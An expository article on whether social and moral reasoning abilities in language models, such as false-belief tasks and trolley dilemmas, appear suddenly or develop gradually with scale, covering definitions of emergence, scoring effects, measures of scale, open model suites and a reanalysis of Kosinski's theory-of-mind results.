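# Detecting whether social and moral reasoning emerge suddenly or develop gradually as language models scale

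## The question, its terms and the rival answers

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Larger models pass tests of social and moral reasoning that smaller ones fail, but researchers disagree about how this change happens. Some think that such an ability is absent up to a certain size and then appears within a short stretch of growth. Others think that it develops steadily from weaker forms, which a coarse test misses until they are nearly complete. This matters in practice because steady development would let people anticipate an ability, while an abrupt appearance might not.

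Researchers use stories like this one, adapted from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. When Sean comes back to read, he looks in the box, because he doesn't know that Anna moved the book.

In one moral dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone at a switch can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. There is no agreed answer to whether they should. People who judge actions by their outcomes tend to say yes, and people who believe in a duty never to kill an innocent person tend to object.

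Suppose we give both problems to ten models that differ only in size, and the seven smallest answer "box" about half the time while the three largest answer "box" nearly always. The eighth model may have acquired something that the seventh lacked. But the seventh may have been very close to the right answer, or a second copy of it, trained from different random starting numbers, might have passed. The trolley problem is even harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious whether a model would be acquiring a habit of giving the verdict most people give or some capacity to weigh five deaths against one killing.

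### What the tests measure

Sean's story is a false-belief task, the standard test for theory of mind. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task for children in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi and some chocolate.

A correct answer to a false-belief story proves very little on its own, because a model that always names the first location would answer "box" without keeping track of what Sean saw. Careful studies therefore add a true-belief control, which is the same story except that Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so "basket" is correct. Only a model whose answer changes with what Sean saw gets both right. The control also detects failure to follow the story, and *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language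 Models* (2025) uses it as a baseline to separate poor comprehension from a missing theory of mind.

Trott and colleagues wrote twelve such stories in sixteen versions each, varying which location came first and which came last. They gave them to a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, with some extra training in following instructions. They measured its preference with a log-odds score, log p(box) − log p(basket) in Sean's case, which is zero when the model has no preference and positive when it leans towards the box. GPT-3 preferred the correct location in 74.5% of passages, while human participants who passed attention checks were right 82.7% of the time. Varying the order mattered because GPT-3 leaned towards the starting location when the story mentioned it first. Because these results cover one model at one point in time, they can't show whether the ability emerged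 suddenly or developed gradually.

Moral judgement is the verdict on a case, such as "pull the switch", while moral reasoning is the weighing of considerations that leads to the verdict. Psychologists disagree about how closely the two are connected in people. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a rationalist tradition including Lawrence Kohlberg treats judgement as the output of deliberate reasoning, while intuitionists hold that the verdict typically comes from a quick, emotional intuition. If people can reach verdicts without reasoning, so can a model. A curve of rising agreement with human verdicts therefore tracks moral judgement, and its shape alone is not evidence of how moral reasoning develops.

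### What it means for a model to grow

Scale is the size of a training run. One can measure it by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text, the compute (the total arithmetic that training took), or the pretraining loss the model reaches (how badly it still predicts text).

Researchers can also study growth either by comparing finished models of different sizes or by following a single model through training using checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way. Pythia, a family of fully open models that researchers often use for this, has 154 checkpoints per training run: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every thousand steps up to step 143,000.

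Sudden change during training is easily confused with sudden change across model sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that Pythia models learn certain small skills abruptly during training, and that larger models learn them earlier on average. So each skill appears suddenly, but the point in training at which it appears shifts gradually as models get bigger. If a large model learns a skill just before its training ends, and a slightly smaller one would have learned it just after, only the larger model will have the skill when training is finished.

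The last distinction is between base models and post-trained ones. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, act as an assistant or reason at length. Van Duijn and colleagues note that base models, especially small ones, often have trouble with the question format itself. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to alternative endings of the story. Comparing a small base model with a large post-trained one varies both size and training, so a jump in performance between them may have little to do with size.

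### One definition, three claims

The main term in this debate is "emergent", and its usual meaning in the field comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues. They define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They add that performance on a graph stays near random up to a critical scale and is well above random after it, and that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their account makes three claims: the ability is absent below some size, it appears abruptly, and its appearance is unpredictable. Wei and colleagues connect absence to unpredictability with a "thus", and their account relies heavily on that inference.

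*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects results on three-digit addition from the GPT-3 series. The model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the apparent jump from 8% to 80% could have been quite a gradual rise across that thirteenfold range.

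Whether an ability counts as absent also depends on the score used. Wei and colleagues re-examined six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of over 200 tests. Cross-entropy loss, a penalty that shrinks as a model gives the right answer more probability, was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was no better than guessing. The small models were therefore improving in some way, but it is less clear whether they were improving at the tasks themselves. On the three multiple-choice tasks in the set, the loss fell for wrong answers too, because larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong answers diverged only around the scale at which accuracy began to rise sharply.

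Abruptness and unpredictability can also occur separately. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. Wei and colleagues sorted all the BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found that performance on "moral permissibility" was better than random but did not correlate with scale. That curve has no threshold, yet nobody could use it to predict the next model's score.

The same sorting put two social tests, "social iqa" and "strange stories", in the emergent group. Social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the five task labels with the highest share of emergent tasks. "Simple ethical questions" went into the group that improves smoothly. Two of the paper's authors sorted the tasks by inspecting the curves, and they concede that "near-random" leaves room for opinion, so the sorting is better treated as a starting point than as a finding.

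Other writers define "emergent" differently. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and holds that no one has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent because they arise from interactions among many simple components, and that researchers who argue over scores overlook this. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, whose view Berti and colleagues adopt as their standard, require an identifiable mechanism inside the model and regard an accuracy curve of any shape as insufficient. Under any of these definitions, an ability could grow smoothly and still be emergent. The narrower word "jump" is therefore more useful here. It means a change in ability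 too abrupt to predict from the trend in smaller or earlier models.

### Five explanations of the same curve

The simplest explanation is that ability grows smoothly, with each model slightly better than the next smaller one, and that apparent jumps come from testing too few sizes. The best evidence for this is a large analysis by Sun and Wang, described by Berti and colleagues. It covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The fitted curves bend, level off and sometimes fall, but they do so continuously. However, pooling thousands of unrelated models can hide real jumps. If one family jumps at 7 billion parameters and another at 20 billion, the pooled curve will rise gradually between those sizes.

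According to the pass-mark explanation, the curve does jump, but only because of how answers are scored. Suppose four models of increasing size give the correct answer, "box", a probability of 20%, 35%, 49% and 55% against "basket". A test that records only the preferred answer will mark them fail, fail, fail, pass, although the last increase was the smallest of the three. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reported emergent abilities come from scores of this sort. A graded score would show the earlier improvement, but anyone can invent a graded score that rises smoothly, and *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) warns that a score that ignores the structure of a task is unlikely to measure progress towards it.

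Baherwani and colleagues provide the most telling evidence on whether the model itself changes abruptly. They followed Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, and recorded the probability of the correct next word, so the result can't be an artifact of a pass mark. The probability stayed tiny for most of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same point, several attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier words the model draws on, went from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating it on the relevant words. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the change, most of the skill appeared there too. That is much better evidence than a coincidence in time, which is what *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's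 Lifetime* (2024) offers. It found that around training step 1,000, the geometry of the models' internal activity changed sharply and performance on language tasks climbed rapidly. However, the Pythia skills were tasks such as continuing a repeated string or working out which of two names completes a sentence. Tracking what a character such as Sean believes may or may not depend on a change of that kind.

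A different possibility is that nothing changes abruptly except the sum. To get Sean right, a model plausibly has to follow where the book is, register who was in the room, infer that people don't know what they didn't see, and predict Sean's action from his belief instead of from the facts. Three out of four is no use. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image-generating models, puts this into a toy formula. Suppose an ability needs *n* components, and at each time step the model has the same chance *p* of learning any one of them, independently and for good. The probability that it has the full ability by time *t* is then

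$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With *p* = 0.1 and four components, the probability that the model has any given component roughly doubles, from 41% after five steps to 88% after twenty. The probability that it has all four grows about twentyfold over the same period, from 3% to 60%.

Some theoretical work also supports the joint-components explanation. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, analysed a simplified kind of network and showed that a single linking fact can suddenly make many inferences available if the network already has the premises. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) derives that a model competent at single skills should reach at least similar competence at pairs of skills after a tenfold increase in scale, and at groups of four after another tenfold increase. Unlike the rival explanations, this one allows a rise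 to be steep and yet quite predictable, provided that someone has been measuring the components.

A final possibility is that sudden jumps come from chance. Training starts from random numbers, and on this view a model of a given size either gains the ability or doesn't, and size changes only the odds. Researchers usually train one model per size, so an unlucky run at one size followed by a lucky run at the next looks like a threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of starting points and found this pattern, with runs clustering into successes and failures while the share of successes rose gradually.

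The five explanations lead to different expectations once one looks past a single curve of passes and fails:

| Explanation | Pass rate as models grow | Graded score on the same items | Repeated runs at one size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | Gradual, once enough sizes fill the gaps | Gradual | Similar to one another |
| Pass mark | Flat, then steep | Gradual, including along the flat stretch | Similar, except close to the mark |
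| Abrupt learning | Flat, then steep | Flat, then steep | Each run changes abruptly, though perhaps at different times |
| Joint components | Flat, then steep | Low for a long time on the whole task, gradual on each component | Similar if the components come in at similar times |
| Chance | Jumpy with one run per size, gradual in the average of many | High and low clusters | Some succeed and some fail |

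The five explanations can overlap. The Pythia results support three of them at once, because the skills appeared abruptly, needed several attention heads to be in place together, and appeared at different times depending on the random start. The deeper divide is between smooth growth and the pass mark, under which no individual model ever changes suddenly, and the other three explanations, under which some do.

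### The same dispute about children

Developmental psychologists have argued for decades over whether children pass through stages or improve steadily, and the language-model studies have borrowed their tests and vocabulary. In Wimmer and Perner's original sample, as van Duijn and colleagues report it, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right cupboard, against 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. The meta-analysis by Henry Wellman and colleagues (2001) is the usual reference for how success rises with age across many such studies. A rising group percentage doesn't show which view is right, because it could come equally well from children who each become a little more reliable every month or from children who each switch overnight at different ages. The best-known stage theory of moral development is Kohlberg's.

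Psychologist Michal Kosinski gave eleven language models theory-of-mind tests used with children. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), the controversial conclusion was that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models or the classic tasks do not measure it in humans. A less dramatic possibility is that the tasks measure theory of mind in children but not in models. Tomer Ullman rewrote a story about a mislabelled bag to make the bag transparent, which removes the false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original test but missed the change.

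### Three kinds of precursor

If an ability develops from a precursor, it should be possible to find that precursor. A precursor is a weaker form of the ability, one of its component skills, or an internal representation of it, in a model that does not yet pass the full test. People often treat these three as the same thing, which causes much confusion.

A model might also have the same ability in a weaker form. It might still answer "basket" but give "box" noticeably more probability when Sean was out of the room than when he was watching. Or it might pass when the story ends "Sean thinks the book is in the" and fail when it ends "Sean goes to get the book from the". Passing only the first version may not show even this weaker ability. Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" made GPT-3 more likely to favor the original location in general, presumably because people tend to write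 "he thinks" when he is wrong. A model could score well on false-belief stories through that association alone, so the true-belief control is needed to detect it.

A component skill is one that the full ability requires and that is also useful on its own. In *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), eight language models did reasonably well at inferring what the characters in a story perceive, but struggled to infer what the characters believe as a result. Such a model can report that a character did not see an object being moved to a basket and still predict that the character will look for it there.

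A model may also contain information that its answers do not yet reflect. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activations to detect, say, where Sean believes the book is. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer out of the model, and that the model may not use the information a probe decodes. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter that information and see whether the answer changes.

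None of these findings implies the others. A model can infer what people perceive without favouring the right belief even slightly. It can favour the right belief because of a verbal habit, without representing anyone's belief. And a probe can detect a belief representation in a model whose answers are no better than chance. So a study that finds gradual improvement in inferring who saw what, for instance, does not show whether false-belief reasoning itself developed gradually or suddenly.

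For the same reason, a gradual precursor does not rule out a real jump in the full ability. In the toy calculation above, each component improves steadily, while the full ability barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Whether that rise counts as a jump depends on whether measurements of the components in smaller models could have been used to predict when the full ability would appear.

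## Choosing the models and the measure of scale

Whether an ability seems to appear abruptly depends partly on which models researchers plot and how they measure scale. The four measures of scale are parameters, training text (counted in tokens, which are words and pieces of words), compute and pretraining loss. Each spaces the same models differently along the horizontal axis, so a curve that rises steeply on one measure may rise gently on another.

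### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameter count is the usual measure of scale, since developers tend to put it in a model's name. The count includes a lookup table that converts tokens into the network's internal code and back, and in a small model this table can hold most of the parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) recommends leaving it out. Pythia's two smallest original models differ 2.3-fold in total parameters (70 and 160 million), but 4.5-fold without the table (19 and 85 million). Mixture-of-experts models need a similar correction because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the smaller number to estimate the model's compute.

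The standard estimate of compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (0.3 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²² operations. OLMo 2 is a more recent open family from the Allen Institute for AI. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on 5 trillion tokens in the main stage, which comes to 3.9 × 10²³ operations. This model is nearly the same size as the largest Pythia model but used about 18 times as much compute, or about 20 times counting the 0.6 trillion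 tokens of a later training stage.

Suppose the Pythia model got 55% of false-belief stories right and the OLMo 2 model got 85%. Plotted against parameter count, the score would rise 30 points for an 8% increase in size, which would look like a sudden jump. Plotted against compute, the same rise would be spread over about four doublings, or roughly 7 points per doubling.

The two axes, model size and training compute, are proportional if every model in a family trains on the same amount of text. This holds for all eight GPT-3 models that Wei and colleagues list, which each trained on 300 billion tokens. In Google's LaMDA family, by contrast, the 137-billion-parameter model was twice as large as the 69-billion one but used 4.6 times the compute.

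The number of pretraining tokens can determine whether model size seems to matter. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then gave them the same further training in maths. With 80 billion tokens of pretraining, the small model scored 12.1% on maths problems and the large one 11.3%. With 160 billion, the scores were 12.8% and 22.0%.

### Pretraining loss

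Pretraining loss can reflect both model size and the amount of training text, because it falls as either increases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The tests were twelve datasets covering six kinds of task in each language, such as reading comprehension, commonsense inference and exam questions, but none tested theory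 of mind.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute, the three large models followed separate curves on most tasks. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, and school maths problems in English and Chinese), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The 28 smaller models never got clearly above chance on these four. On the two exam collections, the flat stretch remained when they measured the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain it.

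However, improvement began at the 2.2 threshold and was gradual from there. These results better support the claim that an ability can be absent at first and its later appearance hard to predict than the claim that it appears abruptly.

A gradual climb in loss can still look like a leap across model sizes. Du and colleagues use a standard formula for how loss falls with size when the number of tokens is fixed:

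$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the lowest loss a model of any size could reach, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants researchers fit to the data. Because *α* is usually small, a modest drop in loss requires a much larger model. If *α* were 0.1 and *L*<sub>∞</sub> were 1.7, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 would require a model about nine times as large. An ability that developed steadily over that interval would seem to appear in one step if each model in the family were ten times as large as the last.

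Later work partly supports the loss-based view. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models learned a simplified recall task after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes learned it at about the same loss. Berti and colleagues describe methods that predict task scores from pretraining loss, including beyond known thresholds. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with similar loss sometimes performed differently on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and that a model with lower loss sometimes did worse. Liu, Sun and colleagues point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) that total loss falls smoothly even while a model acquires particular skills suddenly. Stories about mistaken beliefs are probably a tiny part of the training text, so a model could get much better at them with almost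 no effect on its average loss.

Losses measured on different text or with different tokenizers aren't comparable, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. OLMo 2 had a higher training loss than its predecessor because the training data had changed, yet its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 on a set of benchmarks where the predecessor averaged 50.7. A plot against training loss would therefore make the better model look less developed. Researchers can avoid this by measuring every model on the same unseen text and expressing its loss in bits per character, which accounts for differences between tokenizers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 31 models and twelve benchmarks in which this measure had a correlation of about −0.95 with scores. That makes it a reasonable common axis for different model families, although it may not correlate as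 strongly with false-belief reasoning.

### Finished models or checkpoints

Comparing finished models of several sizes is the most direct way to study scale, but it gives few data points, each usually from a single training run. Even in Pythia, size more than doubles between the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, which leaves the same kind of gap as in the GPT-3 addition results.

Checkpoints saved during training provide many more data points than finished models. Because successive checkpoints share an architecture and a random initialization, they can also show whether an individual model changes abruptly, which finished models can't. But they can't show the effect of model size, since the number of parameters stays the same throughout training.

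A checkpoint also differs from a model that finished training on the same amount of text. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters towards the end of a run, and Qi and colleagues warn that checkpoints from before this has finished may perform below their potential. A late rise in scores may therefore come from the training schedule. It may also come from new data. OLMo 2 has a second training stage with more instruction examples and maths, so a jump at the start of that stage would be weak evidence about the effect of scale. The finished 13-billion-parameter model is an average of four versions from that stage, so no single run produced it.

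Early checkpoints have a different problem. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave an early Pythia checkpoint the words "The keys to the cabinet", and it ranked "is" above "are". When they passed the same internal state through the finished model's output layer, "are" ranked higher. The internal state already contained the information, but the early output layer couldn't yet express it. The date when a model starts answering correctly may therefore be when its output layer becomes able to express information the model already had.

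The spacing of checkpoints limits how sharp a change we can detect. If a score rises from 50% to 90% between two neighbouring checkpoints, the rise may have taken one training step or all of the steps between them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. All the models with more than one layer abruptly improved at using earlier parts of a prompt, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so one of them falls inside that range. If they were 20 billion tokens apart, the change would be over before the first one.

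Comparing checkpoints across model sizes can reveal things that finished models alone, or the checkpoints of a single model, would miss. Biderman and colleagues made this comparison with Pythia and found that, after step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern throughout training. Finished models would have shown that the pattern differed by size but not when it began, and the checkpoints of one small model would have missed it.

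Liu and colleagues combined the designs across families, testing about 20 checkpoints from each of several OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and LLM360 models on 91 simple tasks. The models ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They first reached a given accuracy at different points in training but learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. The orders agreed only when the accuracy threshold was fixed, not when it was set relative to each model's best score. Still, the result suggests that researchers can compare the order of skills across families more safely than their timing. For Sean's story, they could check whether models generally learn who saw the book move before they learn to predict where Sean will look.

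### Comparisons that mislead

Pooling models from different families can create a jump as well as hide one. In this invented example, the numbers are percentages of false-belief items answered correctly:

| Family | 1B | 3B | 10B | 30B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 52 | 54 | – | – |
| B | – | – | 86 | 88 |
| **A and B pooled** | **52** | **54** | **86** | **88** |
| C | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
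| E | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| **C, D and E averaged** | **50** | **63** | **77** | **90** |

Plotting a separate curve for each model family avoids two errors. The first is seeing a sudden jump that no family made. Suppose families A and B each improve by two points, but B had better training data. Pooling their scores could then produce a 32-point jump. The second error is missing jumps that did occur. If families C, D and E each jump by 40 points at a different size, their average can rise in almost a straight line.

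Proprietary models are harder to place on the graph. Walsh and colleagues give no compute figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. They also couldn't estimate one for the Mistral models, though some are downloadable, because the number of training tokens is unknown. Published sizes for closed models are often guesses, and a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten can make gradual improvement look sudden. Results from such models can show that an ability exists, but they are poor evidence of whether it develops suddenly or gradually with scale.

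Post-training can raise or lower a model's scores, which can distort comparisons between models. In tests of models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* found that post-training improved general comprehension but tended to lower accuracy on the harder theory-of-mind tasks. It is safest to compare base models, or models that have all had the same post-training.

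Distillation means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The compute formula doesn't count the training of the larger model, so a distilled model can have an ability that a model of its size would not have learned from ordinary text. Training on synthetic text, which developers often generate with language models, can have a similar but weaker effect. For example, the later-stage data for OLMo 2 includes over 10 billion tokens of synthetic maths.

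Parameter counts are especially misleading when comparing models from different years, because small models in use in 2026 outperform much larger ones from 2022 on many tests. Qwen3-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* puts its training compute at 3.7 × 10²³ operations, more than the 3.1 × 10²³ that Wei and colleagues give for GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters. So if Qwen3-1.7B passes a test that GPT-3 failed, that doesn't show the ability needs little scale. Performance depends on data as well as compute. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B, a Meta model from 2023, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, thanks to more training tokens and better-filtered data.

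### Open model suites

These problems are easiest to control in open suites, whose developers publish the training details and many of the models or checkpoints. The compute figures below are for the largest model in each suite.

| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Released models or checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight main sizes, 70M to 12B | 0.3T each | 2.2 × 10²² | 154 per model, closely spaced at the start, then every 2.1B tokens |
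| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T, 4.05T, 5.6T, 6.6T | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Thousands in all, 267 of them for the 1B model |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | About 6.1T, 5.7T | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Checkpoints from every stage, but none between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2T | 2.0 × 10²³ | One about every 94B tokens |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | About 1.3T | 5 × 10²² | 360 |
| EvoLM | 1B, 4B | Up to 0.32T | 8 × 10²¹ | Over 100 finished models, with and without post-training |

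*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) gives the count for the smallest OLMo 2 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token count for SmolLM3, and *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) gives the token count for Amber. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also lists Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open alternatives.

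Pythia is the best controlled of these suites because models of every size were trained on the same text in the same order. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends it to ten runs at each of five sizes, which helps separate the effect of size from random variation between runs. Running the models at 32-bit precision, as *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) does, is a practical precaution because of a known problem with the 16-bit precision used in training.

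The Pythia models aren't very capable. Du and colleagues note that even the largest does no better than chance on MMLU and on the school maths problems. Pythia may therefore be useful for finding precursors of false-belief reasoning, even if none of its models reaches the full ability. The OLMo models are much stronger, but they differ from one another in more than parameter count. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on over a third more tokens than the 7-billion one, and the 32-billion one also uses a different form of attention.

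## Scoring the answers without creating or hiding a jump

The shape of the curve depends on how researchers turn answers into scores, so it can mislead even when the series of models is well chosen. Strict scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump, while lenient scoring can hide a jump or give credit for progress that has little to do with the ability being tested.

### How all-or-nothing scoring bends a curve

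The pass-mark explanation owes most of its influence to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start by assuming that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the model grows. If it follows a power law, the probability of getting one token right is

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. This probability rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has *L* tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

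$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

The longer the answer, the later and more steeply the accuracy rises:

| Chance of getting each part right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All of 5 parts right | 3% | 17% | 59% | 90% |
| All of 16 parts right | 0.002% | 0.3% | 19% | 72% |

Counting the incorrect tokens instead gives about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. Schaeffer and colleagues use a version of this called token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer.

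They tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they required every digit to be right, the ability to give four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers completely right than chance would predict. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the scoring rule shaped the curve. But the largest model was 26 times the size of the next one, so these results can't rule out an abrupt change in *p* between those two sizes.

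Schaeffer and colleagues checked an existing hand-made list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench and found that they appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores. Two of those scores accounted for over 92% of the cases. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two scores overall. In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities, to rescore the multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped, and the jumps disappeared.

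The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. But when the researchers counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but abruptly when they had to get every image in a series right.

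These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. Their derivation assumes that *p* grows smoothly, and if *p* jumps, *p*<sup>*L*</sup> will jump too.

### Recalculating Kosinski's false-belief results

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used an unusually strict form of all-or-nothing scoring. It tested eleven models on 40 false-belief tasks. Half involved a moved object, as in Sean's story. In the other half, a character finds a closed container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate".

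Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. In the popcorn task's controls, the character looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Its reversed versions swap popcorn and chocolate. A model solved a task only if it got all eight scenarios right.

The version published in the journal PNAS, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), describes this rule in its abstract but doesn't give the number of answers required per scenario. The full description in the earlier version lists two prompts for each scenario. One tested whether the model could identify what was really in the bag, and the other tested whether it could predict what the character would believe. A model therefore had to complete sixteen prompts correctly to solve one task.

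If the parts of a task were independent and equally hard, a model that solved a share *T* of the tasks would have got each of *n* parts right with probability *T*<sup>1/*n*</sup>. The last two columns below use this formula, with *n* = 8 for scenarios and *n* = 16 for prompts:

| Model | Tasks solved | Implied success per scenario | Implied success per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smaller and older models | 0% | Up to 72% | Up to 85% |
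| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 5% | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 20% | 82% | 90% |
| ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) | 75% | 96% | 98% |

On these assumptions, the leap from 20% to 75% of tasks solved corresponds to a rise from 90% to 98% of prompts answered correctly. That is still a substantial improvement, since the share of wrong answers falls by a factor of about five. Scores of zero are even less informative. A model that solves none of 40 tasks could have a true success rate of up to about 7% (at 95% confidence), which corresponds to getting 85% of the prompts right. Nearly all of the development could therefore happen while the curve is flat.

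However, errors within a task are unlikely to be independent, because a model that finds a story confusing will probably get several of its prompts wrong. Without the independence assumption, a model that solves 20% of tasks could get between 20% of prompts right, if it fails every prompt in the other tasks, and 95%, if it fails only one prompt in each. For a model that solves 75% of tasks, the range is 75% to 98%. If both models got half the prompts right in the tasks they failed, the rise would be from 60% to about 88% of prompts, not from 90% to 98%. The recalculation shows that a small improvement per prompt could have produced the leap, but checking whether it did requires the scores on individual prompts.

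Changes to the tasks and the scoring also moved the point at which the ability seemed to appear. In an earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), which had no true-belief controls, davinci-002 solved 70% of tasks, compared with 5% in the later version. Kosinski reports the effects of the two main revisions separately for davinci-003, whose score fell from 90% to 60% when he corrected the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls.

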